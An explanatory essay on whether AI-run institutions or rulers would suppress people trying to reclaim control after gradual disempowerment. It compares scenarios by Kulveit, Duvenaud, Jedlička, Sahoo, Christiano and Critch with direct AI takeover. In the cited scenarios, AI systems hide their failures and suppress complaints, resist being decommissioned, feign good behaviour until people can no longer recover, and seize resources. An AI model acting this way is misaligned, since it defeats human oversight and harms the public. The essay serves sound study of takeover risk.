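# Whether humans who try to reclaim control from AI-run systems would be suppressed

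## What gradual disempowerment is, and what reclaiming control would mean

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the idea at a time when most writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt either with people misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, or with AI systems abruptly turning on people. The paper described a slower process that no one has to plan. Companies, ministries and media firms hand work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, those that refuse lose out to those that agree, and eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. The idea has since spread beyond researchers, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario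 you've never heard of* (2026) quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

If this happened, some people would presumably notice and try to get their influence back. Reclaiming control means any organised attempt to do that, from votes, lawsuits and strikes to sabotage and revolt. It is unclear whether AI-run systems that had only neglected people would respond by acting against them. Nobody has observed this situation, so all the evidence is indirect. The answer depends largely on what people would still have to bargain with, which follows from the argument for disempowerment itself.

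### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Economies, states and cultures currently produce results that people can, on the whole, live with. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning version, July 2025) attributes this to two mechanisms. The explicit one is that people vote and choose what to buy. The implicit one is that institutions need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so an institution that lets its people sicken or starve damages itself. The implicit mechanism is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

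David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best available way to produce growth. If AI becomes a better way, states lose that reason to treat their citizens well, even if every official still cares about people.

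Taxes show how this would work. A government that depends on income tax has a stake in whether its people are healthy and employed, and it would have much less of one if most of its revenue came from AI companies. The nearest existing parallel is rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws this parallel with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It holds better for political influence than for living standards. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman have little say over their rulers but are fairly well off by world standards, so the paper is wrong to say that most of them live in abject poverty.

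Rulers have similarly always depended on many people to exercise military and administrative power, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, treats the loss of this check as one of the main ways AI could concentrate power, since AI agents could be far more loyal than any human army. The overview also acknowledges that scholars still debate how much conscription contributed to democracy, so the military half of the argument has weaker historical support than its ubiquity suggests.

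Many people reject the argument at its claim about jobs. Economists have long pointed out that there is no fixed amount of work, and the theory of comparative advantage implies that people could always sell their labour at some wage. Duvenaud accepts the theory but replies that dealing with people can cost more than their work is worth. For example, employers would not want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, setting aside that the law forbids it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that machines may eventually do everything people can do for less than it costs to feed a person. This is a reasonable answer to the economists' objection, but it assumes AI that outperforms people at almost everything, including physical work, and it gives no date for when that would happen.

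A second doubt is that voters would use the state to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy, culture and the state influence one another. Firms that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping opinion, and the resulting policies will increase their profits, which will fund more of both. Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. 80,000 Hours' introductory guide, *Gradual disempowerment*, describes the likelihood of such scenarios as very uncertain, and lists among the counter-arguments that advanced AI might itself help people foresee the problem and avoid it.

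Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps more comfortably than now, but have no influence over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure basic needs or freedoms. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because keeping people fed, housed and free takes a good deal of land and energy, and people without influence cannot stop others from using that land and energy for something else. People also have different reasons to act in each condition, since comfortable people have something to lose by resisting and destitute people may have very little.

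Neither condition is permanent by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong, effective influence). It distinguishes a low score at some moment from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that no realistic means of restoring influence remain. Under that definition, whether the loss is permanent depends on attempts to reclaim control.

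### Obedient AI and the people it does not obey

Much technical work on AI safety aims at intent alignment. The definition comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI A aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This definition covers A's motive but not its competence. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned.

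The definition also leaves out everyone other than H. An AI aligned with a landlord will help the tenants only as far as the landlord wants. If an AI aligned with a secret police force were good at finding dissidents, that would not be a technical failure. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods researchers use to make AI well behaved are dual-use, and that some operators already use them for censorship and manipulation.

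People might have AI systems of their own, which Duvenaud regards as the biggest reason for hope. With loyal and far-sighted advisers, they could spot the danger early and organise. But good advice does not remove coordination problems. Many people saw the First World War coming, for example, and it still happened. Governments may also not permit such advisers. Most people agree that an AI should refuse to help build a bomb, and a government could extend that refusal to organising an effective protest. Duvenaud thinks the state might keep fully obedient systems while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions".

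### Who might do the suppressing

Suppression is action meant to stop people from reclaiming control. It could come from a government or an elite using AI as a tool. Their motive would be the old human one of keeping power or wealth, and the AI would be perfectly intent-aligned. With AI, a crackdown that once required an army's consent might require only a few people's instructions.

Suppression could also come from an institution that AI runs in pursuit of an assigned goal. For example, an AI managing a logistics company might be told to keep deliveries on time. It could treat a blockade as a cause of late deliveries and hire guards or seek an injunction, without having any view about human freedom. The people nominally in charge may be little help. 80,000 Hours' guide describes hypothetical company boards that overrule their AI and see the share price plummet, and officials who no longer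 understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them.

Some early experiments support worrying about institutions separately from the AI systems inside them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that well-behaved parts can make up a badly behaved whole. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues that compared single AI agents with multi-agent organisations, all built from models trained to follow the ethical principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but scored worse on the ethical criteria. Großmann notes that no study of this kind showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the lower ethical scores might partly reflect existing flaws. None of these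 studies involved suppressing anyone.

Finally, AI systems might act on goals that no operator gave them. The LessWrong overview of power concentration quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares a small group using superhuman AI to seize power with a misaligned, power-seeking AI seizing power for itself. The AI's capabilities are the same in both cases, and only the beneficiary differs. AI systems with their own goals could resist people's attempts to regain control without having staged a direct takeover (a deliberate seizure of power against human wishes), though such resistance might well lead to one.

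People's options depend on which of these they face. Rulers have interests, fears and rivals, so people can bargain with them. An AI-run institution may change course at once if somebody with the authority and technical access rewrites its goal, but it may not respond to anything else. It is unclear what people could offer AI systems that pursue their own ends. In practice, the cases will be hard to tell apart. When a minister bans a march on the advice of an AI system, an outsider may have no way of knowing whose purpose the ban serves.

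### Neglect and suppression

Neglect is harm that comes from people's interests being ignored, without anyone acting against them. For example, an AI-run utility might sell a region's electricity to data centres because they pay more, leaving households cold in the winter. The utility gives no weight to the households' warmth, but it isn't trying to harm them. It would be suppression if the households then organised a mass refusal to pay their bills and the utility got the organisers' bank accounts frozen to break up the campaign. The two differ in aim rather than severity, since the cold may kill more people than the frozen accounts do.

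Disempowerment can also last without suppression. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, so people get less practice at exercising it, which makes bypassing it again look even more sensible. Eventually people still have the vote and formal authority, but lack the expertise and standing to contest anything. Suppression would be unnecessary in that world because nobody would seriously try to reclaim control.

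### From the ballot to the barricade

The mildest attempts use existing institutions, as when people vote for a party that promises to restore human control or go to court. Both methods depend on someone being able to carry out the result, and both are slow. If AI-driven change is fast enough, a government elected to deal with one problem may take office facing another. Strikes work by withholding labor, so they put no pressure on an employer that no longer needs it. Mass protest relies on numbers, disruption, and the reluctance of police and soldiers to attack a crowd.

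Switching systems off, by lawful order or by sabotage, can work even if nobody needs human labour. It requires access to the machines and a population prepared to do without whatever they supply, which by then might include food deliveries and hospital care. The only step beyond that is revolt. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, strikes and uprisings "won't have any bite" if all economic and military activity is automated. That claim depends heavily on automation being complete, because two hundred technicians can still shut a port that cannot run without them.

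The responses also range in severity. The mildest is concession, which means giving protesters part of what they ask for. A rich automated economy can easily afford to concede income, and doing so leaves the arrangement unchanged, whereas conceding a share of power lets people press for more. The next is to ignore the attempt, so that neglect continues. Surveillance identifies the organisers, often before they have organised much. Legal bans make the attempt itself an offence; Duvenaud imagines a society in which it becomes illegal in effect to advocate "speciesist" policies, which favour humans over AI. The most severe response is force, from imprisonment to killing.

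The harshness of a regime's response need not match the force of the challenge. A regime can ignore a general strike, pay armed rebels to stop fighting, or respond to an ordinary election campaign with arrests.

### Four steps to suppression

For neglect to turn into suppression in this way, people have to try to reclaim control, the attempt has to threaten something the other side values, the other side has to prefer suppression to concession, and it has to be able to suppress. As a probability:

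P(suppression) = P(people try) × P(threat, if they try) × P(suppression preferred, if there is a threat) × P(able, if all of that holds)

If each of the four steps is given an invented probability of 70 per cent, multiplying them gives about 24 per cent. If people do resist, the first step is already met, and the result is about 34 per cent. Suppression can therefore be less likely than not even when each step is likely.

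"Prefer" has its usual meaning for a government, but for an AI-run institution it means that suppression ranks above giving way under the assigned goal as the system pursues it. That ranking may depend on details of the goal that nobody thought about when writing it down.

The steps also affect one another. People who expect to lose may never try, and the automation that lets a ruler suppress people also makes them less of a threat. 80,000 Hours raises this as a possible consolation: autocrats repress partly to protect their position, so leaders whose power was guaranteed forever would have no rational reason to restrict speech or torture dissidents, although spite and fanaticism would remain. If that is right, the danger is greatest while people can still do damage but the other side can already beat them. This assumes that rulers know when they are safe. A ruler who is only fairly sure,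 and for whom surveillance and force are nearly free, might keep repressing people as a precaution.

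## What scenario writers say would happen if people pushed back

Writers on gradual disempowerment say much more about how people would lose influence than about what would happen if they tried to regain it. Their passages on resistance are short and speculative, but a reader can still check whether each step follows from the last and whether the writers argue for it or only suggest it.

### Soldiers who can refuse

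In discussing unrest, Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces act as a check on a government. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. The government also can't badly mistreat the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Automation would weaken both checks, since drones have no family ties to the people they are used against.

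This argument is fairly strong. If machines replace the people who could refuse, the refusals stop, provided the machines obey. But Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI "might be able to predict and shut down civil unrest" before it put real pressure on institutions. They support this with a 2021 book on digital repression, which predates the AI systems they have in mind. A few pages later, without new evidence, they drop the "might" and write that an AI-powered security apparatus "would have an unprecedented ability" to prevent unrest, and that this "eliminates the possibility of meaningful protest or revolution".

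There are reasons to doubt that anyone could predict unrest so well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that major upheavals often surprise even the people who take part in them. One reason is that many people join in only once enough others have. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of this, which Jedlička cites, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. If the first of a hundred people will riot alone, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on, then all hundred end up rioting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first and only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so a forecaster would have to know people's thresholds very precisely to tell which one was dangerous.

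A state that can't predict revolts accurately could detain anyone who looks likely to be the first to rebel. It would detain many harmless people, but that may not deter it if detention takes few resources. Bad forecasts might therefore lead to more suppression rather than more successful revolts. Jedlička grants that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to foresee upheavals, or even start them.

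### A state that is hostile to human input

In their most extreme scenarios, Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that pursue their own survival and power and view people "as potential threats or inconveniences to be managed". They also imagine a state apparatus that becomes "actively hostile" to human input. It would treat human decisions as a source of error, delay or security risk, and would either bypass them or formally remove people from certain processes.

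Hostility to human input is different from hostility to humans. A benefits office that stops taking phone calls has shut out human input, but it is neglecting the callers rather than attacking them. Viewing people as threats is closer to suppression. However, the paper does not say what would make someone a threat or what "managing" them would involve. It explains the hostility by saying that states have always tried to preserve themselves, and that their dependence on people used to limit how far they would go. Losing that dependence removes a restraint but doesn't give a state a reason to attack.

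The most obvious reason would be that people had begun to resist, but the paper never follows an attempt to regain control from the first demand to the response. Its closest example is a policy that is meant to protect people but backfires. Suppose that people who have lost their jobs persuade the government to tax AI profits and pay them an income. They now depend on the state's payments, while the state no longer depends on their taxes, and this gives the state leverage over them.

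Nobody has suppressed anyone at that point, but the government could later use the leverage to do so. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of Saudi Arabia, where members of a privileged class hold undemanding jobs funded by oil money. Anyone who makes trouble for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, he said, will probably lose that job "at the very least". A state that can threaten people's jobs in this way might rarely need to use its police against them.

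### Full-time activists

In the same interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026, Duvenaud gives a much fuller account of how a crackdown might begin. In his scenario, people have lost their jobs and live on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. They can become better off only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many become "full-time activists". Politics becomes unstable, and policy depends on "who's winning the activism war this week".

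Duvenaud argues that governments tolerate disruptive protest today partly because most people have jobs and can't spend all day blocking roads. He thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do, the state would have to restrict them, because it would collapse if it let them all agitate as effectively as people can now. Wiblin asked whether this crackdown would be the immediate cause of people losing their political freedom, and Duvenaud agreed that it would.

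Duvenaud expects that any party in office, not only a tyrant, would face the same pressure. In Wiblin's written summary of the argument, unemployed citizens become a "national liability", and democracies that try to preserve these citizens' rights may be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

The first doubtful step is the assumption that free time leads to activism. Retired people already have plenty of free time, and many live largely on state payments, but they mostly vote rather than block roads. Democracies have usually responded by protecting their pensions. That may be because pensioners can still remove a government and working people expect to become pensioners themselves. The comparison therefore does not settle the matter, though it shows that a large group living on state payments need not provoke a crackdown. Duvenaud's only argument that the state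 would collapse is the number of people involved.

The activists in this account also want more income for their own group, often at the expense of other groups, rather than control. Duvenaud compares them to "a bunch of baby birds cheeping". A government could play such groups off against one another. It could also pay all of them more if the economy were growing quickly, and Duvenaud accepts that the total might rise. Whether it chose repression or concession would depend on the drawbacks of each. People who demanded a veto over automation would be harder to buy off, but the interview does not cover them separately.

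### Taking away the means of protest

Duvenaud expects that whatever people use for civil disobedience will become much easier to take away. In early 2022, for example, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement for crossing the US border drove their trucks to Ottawa and stayed there, honking, for about three weeks. Duvenaud argues that nobody will own a big truck once self-driving trucks carry freight.

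The Canadian trucker protest supports Duvenaud's argument less than it seems to. The government ended the protest by invoking emergency powers, under which banks froze some protesters' accounts while police cleared the streets. It did so even though it needed truckers and had no automated police, but it gave up the powers within ten days. A crackdown on one disruptive protest is very different from a lasting loss of political freedom, so Duvenaud has to explain why the restrictions would stay.

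He thinks this would happen because governments would no longer need people to go to work. He believes Canadian health officials would have preferred longer COVID-19 lockdowns, but the government had to shorten them because the economy needed people. In his view, governments can always find reasons to restrict movement, such as health, safety and the environment, and the need for labour barely restrains them. This is a plausible reason for restrictions to outlast an emergency, but he ignores the other things that end them, including courts, elections and officials who think people should be free.

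AI could be the most useful tool for organising, but Duvenaud predicts that civilians would get only weakened versions. This is the best argued part of his account. AI companies already write documents that set out how their models should behave, and they give the models standing instructions called system prompts. Duvenaud expects governments to start legislating the contents of both. Politicians might begin by adding a line that favours some group, to please voters. But if models must obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it, whoever writes the law decides whom people may use AI to organise with or against. Even a country that attracted users by letting them write their own prompts would probably add a line forbidding conspiracy against itself.

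Governments would also have a legitimate reason to intervene. Duvenaud is very worried about people using AI to make biological weapons, but he expects governments to respond to that danger with excessive controls. He suggests that AI systems may be fully loyal to ordinary users only if people physically own them. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, and says this kind of government control is probably why his figure is so high. He does not separately estimate the chance of a crackdown.

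If a government limited civilian AI to prevent opposition, that would be suppression even if the police never arrested anyone. The government could do this before any protest began.

Duvenaud's suggestion that advocating for humans could become illegal in practice is much more speculative. In his story, fast-growing companies and governments come to see people as "meddlesome parasites" who want a huge share of output for themselves, and they call this demand prejudice against AI. This would work only if much of society already believed that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Duvenaud presents the scenario as imaginable and calls himself an amateur in the social sciences.

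### Can people be powerless and too disruptive?

Wiblin noticed "a bit of an internal tension" in this scenario, because people would lose their political power but have more time than ever to make trouble, and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud replied that this was his point, and that people would lose their freedom because they would be such potent activists. He added that the government would no longer need them to move about freely for work.

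The reply does remove the contradiction, because people who can no longer strike can still cause disruption. For example, a few hundred unemployed people can stop traffic by sitting on a motorway.

The timing is more of a problem. Duvenaud's activists appear when 30 or 40 per cent of people have nothing to do, which presumably leaves most of the others in work. The state still needs those workers to travel, and it probably still has human police, so the restraints he expects to vanish would be largely in place. Those restraints would be gone by the time nearly everyone is out of work, but protesters may have much less to disrupt by then, and machines may be guarding what is left.

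Another of his examples suggests a way around this. In the summer of 2025, the province of New Brunswick banned people from walking in the woods because of the fire risk, while industrial activity there continued. A government could similarly let workers travel and confine everyone else. The ban shows that a state can restrict people according to whether the economy needs them, although a fire ban isn't a political crackdown.

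If governments weaken civilian AI early, activists may never become disruptive enough to provoke the crackdown. Duvenaud's chain of events is most plausible in a middle period, when many people are out of work but still have capable AI and ways to obstruct things, and the state can already manage without them. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether it would happen at all.

Wiblin also doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force leaders to take away people's freedom, particularly while people still had wealth and an interest in defending their rights. Duvenaud accepted that leaders might coordinate to avoid this. But he argued, crediting the political scientist Allan Dafoe, that competition could force states to stop investing in their people, since it had once forced them to start. He said Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s, despite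 resistance from its elites, because armies with muskets were beating older kinds of army and it needed educated people to form them.

That would explain why a state might close schools, but not why it would spend money on holding people down, unless they were causing it trouble. The historical argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect neglect, and expecting suppression depends on the activists causing such trouble.

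### When people have no veto left

Elsewhere in the interview, Duvenaud gives a reason to expect the pressure on people to ease once they have lost power. While people still have votes or a veto that matters, he says, there is "immense selection pressure" to get around them. He means cultural pressure rather than policing. AI systems that are good at changing voters' minds, or at getting votes of their own, would gain more resources than other systems, even if nobody planned it. Once these systems had succeeded, what people did would no longer matter much. If people had negotiated "some small niche" by then, there might be little pressure to disempower them further.

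From then on, people would be neglected rather than targeted, though they might live comfortably. Duvenaud thinks they could spend a long period enjoying cheap goods and luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them.

Duvenaud does not expect it to last. After enough growth, land or energy would become scarce, and the rest of society might come to see it as "criminally decadent" to support a few humans on an acre whose resources could instead run millions of digital minds. Wiblin objected that the Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so leaving people some of it would be a small sacrifice. Duvenaud answered that there may be nobody to make such a deal with. He compared people to monkeys living in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government might protect the forest, but without one, some neighbour will always want the next bit of land.

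If Duvenaud is right, people who had never resisted could still lose everything. Acquiescing by giving up their veto would remove one reason for others to act against them, but it would not make them secure. However, this loss is the part of his account furthest in the future, and he says himself that any particular scenario that far ahead sounds far-fetched.

### Losing without suppression

Some attempts to regain control might fail without anyone stopping them. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise voters that AI will never take their jobs, then find no workable way to slow automation. Frustrated voters would elect someone who made the same promise more forcefully, and be frustrated again.

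In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (March 2026), Subramanyam Sahoo writes that disempowerment requires "no malice, no sudden capability jumps, no overt human suppression". In this account, the process starts with AI systems that select information for how well it holds attention. Governments then respond to whatever is most visible and upsetting, and neglect slower problems that matter more. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and pulls analysts away from long-term work. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier, even after people have changed their minds.

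Sahoo models the loss of skill as a decline in C, the capacity of human institutions to contest decisions. Below a certain threshold, C cannot recover, because rebuilding it would take resources that institutions prefer to spend on emergencies and on AI. In Sahoo's simulations, C reaches the threshold within 15 to 20 years. Formal procedures for challenging decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. Nobody has measured C for such institutions or knows where the threshold would be, so these figures describe only the model.

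The paper makes a good case that people could lose control without being suppressed, but that is different from claiming they wouldn't be suppressed if they fought back. It mostly considers procedural resistance, such as auditing a system or challenging one of its decisions, which requires expertise. Sabotage requires much less, since people who can't understand how an AI system allocates electricity may still be able to cut the cable.

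Sahoo's model implies, though the paper does not say so, that a large and angry movement should get a response, because institutions in the model respond to whatever is visible and upsetting. The paper describes governments that repeatedly turn to emergency relief when parts of the economy visibly collapse. Protesters might therefore receive money quickly but no share of power, while the decisions that made them poor continued as before. This is nearly the opposite of the crackdown Duvenaud describes.

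### People who would side with AI

Jedlička, writing in August 2026, thinks both the quiet decline and the easily managed population are unrealistic. The critique focuses on Kulveit and colleagues' paper and on a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In Jedlička's view, these accounts treat people as onlookers, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow the decline, such as organised opposition. Jedlička also says that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution. This describes their later, more confident passage fairly, but the earlier one less so.

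People's beliefs about AI matter here as much as its actions. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, people may organise against AI because they blame it for layoffs that were caused by bad business decisions. Jedlička expects displaced workers to organise more easily than in earlier waves of automation, because many of them will be highly skilled professionals. People who feel that AI is taking away a freedom may also become more determined to restore it, a response that psychologists call reactance.

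Jedlička imagines that opposition to AI would produce an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI entrepreneurs and everyone whose income depends on the industry, including its employees, its service firms and the companies that build its infrastructure. The bloc would have money, political influence and a strong interest in defending the existing order. Its opponents would be "anti-AI radicals" who had lost jobs or autonomy, particularly where governments had failed to compensate or protect them.

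In Jedlička's scenario, human loyalists might do the suppressing. Kulveit and colleagues worry about machines doing it because human soldiers can refuse to fire on people like themselves. Loyalists might not refuse, since they would see the protesters as a threat to their own livelihoods. But if loyalists play the decisive role Jedlička gives them, the AI order still depends on many people. They could change sides, and the government would have to keep them content.

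Duvenaud agrees that technology executives would side with AI, but he thinks people who are already disenfranchised, and have little to lose, may do so too. They may decide that their best option is to campaign for AI rights and "join the winning team". The resistance would then come from people in the middle, who have a lot to lose but no large stake in AI. Jedlička instead expects the disempowered to supply the radicals. If Duvenaud is right, the resistance would be smaller and easier to isolate, because it could not recruit the poorest people.

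Duvenaud does have one piece of evidence that attachment to AI can move people to act. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users had formed close relationships with the model that their outcry made the company reverse its decision. But complaining to a company about a product is very different from opposing other people's political rights. The evidence for Jedlička's loyalist bloc is no stronger. Jedlička says only that "we can plausibly imagine" it, and uses history to illustrate what might happen, not to estimate how likely it is.

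Jedlička suggests that the conflict could come early. People's expectation of transformative AI could cause a sharp break in society, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", possibly before such AI exists. If people acted that soon, their labour would still be valuable and the police would still be human, so they would have much more bargaining power than Duvenaud's activists. They might restrict AI or stop its development.

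People who push back might also lose. Jedlička lists several possible outcomes, including revolutions against AI companies and researchers, and counter-revolutions against those who want to restrain AI. An upheaval that the authorities suppressed could strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or fixing a society's course permanently. Jedlička describes the outcomes as indeterminate and does not say which is most likely.

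## How this route differs from a direct AI takeover

The usual argument for expecting a direct takeover, set out in Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), is that some AI systems will pursue goals and would tend to seek power, because money, computing power and political influence help with almost any goal. If these systems were capable and numerous enough, they might gain that power. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably but thinks the possibility deserves study.

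Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Two of them, incapacitation and disenfranchisement, roughly match Kulveit and colleagues' absolute and relative disempowerment. The third, domination, means that someone holds illegitimate power over people, even if the holder never uses it. After a gradual loss of influence, the power to coerce people might go unused for years, and suppression would begin when someone used it. In a direct takeover, AI systems would probably gain that power and use it in the same episode.

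### The two routes side by side

The table compares the simplest version of each route.

| | Suppression after gradual loss | Direct takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | People, by trying to regain influence | AI systems |
| What triggers the violence | An attempt that threatens something rulers, owners or AI-run institutions value | A moment when seizing power looks likely to succeed |
| Must the AI be misaligned? | No, if a person orders the suppression | Yes |
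| Must AI systems coordinate? | No, an existing chain of command can direct them | Yes, unless one system is strong enough alone |
| Capability needed | Enough to replace most workers, soldiers and officials, but little more for the crackdown itself | Enough to defeat states that people still run |
| Warning | Probably years | Possibly none |
| Who could still stop it | Anyone whose orders the systems still follow | Developers and governments beforehand, perhaps nobody afterwards |

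Who acts first is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A government could weaken civilian AI before anyone protested, and an AI system could attack people because it expected them to switch it off. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people partly so that they can't switch it off. That would be a direct takeover, but it would also suppress an attempt to regain control before anyone had made one.

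The two routes also differ in the capabilities they require. In a direct takeover, AI has to overcome the people who still run the armies, power stations and data centres. After a gradual loss of control, AI already runs them, so a crackdown might need only ordinary abilities such as recognising faces, freezing accounts and flying drones. But the gradual route still requires capable AI, because AI would first have to be good enough to replace most of the people who run those systems now.

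Warning may matter less than people expect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the September 1973 military coup against President Salvador Allende in Chile, and says an AI takeover might also give few detectable signs. Chile is an odd example, because an army regiment had attacked the presidential palace with tanks that June. Allende had a warning but too few loyal officers to act on it.

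Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), worries less about a gradual loss of control because it would come with a long warning. People could study it as it happened, and AI could help them respond. By the time a takeover or an AI-enabled coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be pushing hard for it to succeed. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

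This is a good argument that people would know about the problem, but a weaker one that they could do something about it. As the problem becomes clearer over the years, AI systems also replace the workers who could have gone on strike and the soldiers who could have refused orders. People may not find out that a method of resistance has stopped working until they try it.

### Coups that use AI

An AI-assisted coup combines features of both routes. The plotters act first, as AI systems would in a takeover, but the AI obeys them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use advanced AI internally, notes that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI might seize power alone.

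Gradual automation could make a later coup easier, even if nobody was planning one at the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that an arms race will push commanders to replace human operators with AI, since refusing may look irresponsible. Each replacement removes someone a plotter would otherwise have had to persuade.

Governments that fear coups often divide armed force between rival bodies, so that no single one can seize the state. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) finds that dividing control of computing in the same way helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, three security agencies would offer little protection if they all depended on one company's model.

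Control might also pass to a company without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials who still sign the orders while AI-run infrastructure determines which orders they can realistically give. *AI Behind Closed Doors* calls a similar outcome an unintentional power seizure, in which governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations. If a government later tried to regain control, its own defence might rely on the company it was confronting. The government would then be in much the same position as its citizens, and the company would not need force if it could threaten to withdraw the service.

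### When slow loss ends suddenly

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes a slow loss of control that could end in a sudden breakdown. It starts by observing that AI is easier to train on things people can measure, such as reported crime, than on things they want, such as safety. As AI gets better at improving the measurements, those measurements stop reflecting what people wanted. In this scenario, law enforcement systems that aim to reduce complaints and make people feel secure end up hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing citizens.

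There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Large-scale attempts at reform would be "opposed by the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Few other accounts describe suppression without a tyrant or a rebellion. The system suppresses even complaints, a mild way of trying to regain control, because they count against its score.

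The sudden breakdown comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce such systems by accident, and they would behave well at first because good behaviour earns them more influence. They would stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures, after which people probably couldn't get rid of the systems. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders find that the systems ignore an order. The leaders panic and try to respond forcefully, but the response fails for the same reason.

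People's resistance plays only a small part in this breakdown. Christiano gives one example, a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defending itself when people discover its bad behaviour and try to decommission it. Otherwise, society's vulnerability triggers the breakdown, so people who had never resisted would be no safer. Christiano also assumes throughout that intent alignment has failed. He therefore shows how gradual loss of control could lead to a takeover, but says little about a world in which AI obeys.

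People do provoke the conflict in one possible ending to the "production web" story. Andrew Critch told the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and a revised version appears in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI. In the story, companies adopt software that advises managers, then let it replace the managers. Automated companies trade fastest with one another, so firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing gradually form a network that needs no human workers or customers. Goods become cheap and most people live better.

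The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, objectives their software learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors can't understand what the companies are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the network for basic needs. The network then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

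In one of Critch's 2021 versions, people ask their governments to shut the network down. The governments see no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them for survival, so they do nothing. In the 2023 version, the best outcome is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. The worst outcomes are a military conflict with the companies, or extinction before people can organise a defence.

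Of these accounts, this one comes closest to describing neglect that turns violent because people tried to take back control. But Critch and Russell don't explain how the companies acquired the means to fight. They also say little about shareholders, who could presumably still direct an obedient company and spend its profits. The story works only if the companies have stopped serving even their owners, which requires some misalignment, though no AI system has to plot against humanity.

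In Critch's 2021 versions of this process, competition pushes towards the same result whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether or not banks keep up with the automated companies. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest carry on and that person catches up. Shutting down one company might therefore do little to stop the process, whereas a takeover by a single AI system would at least give people an obvious target.

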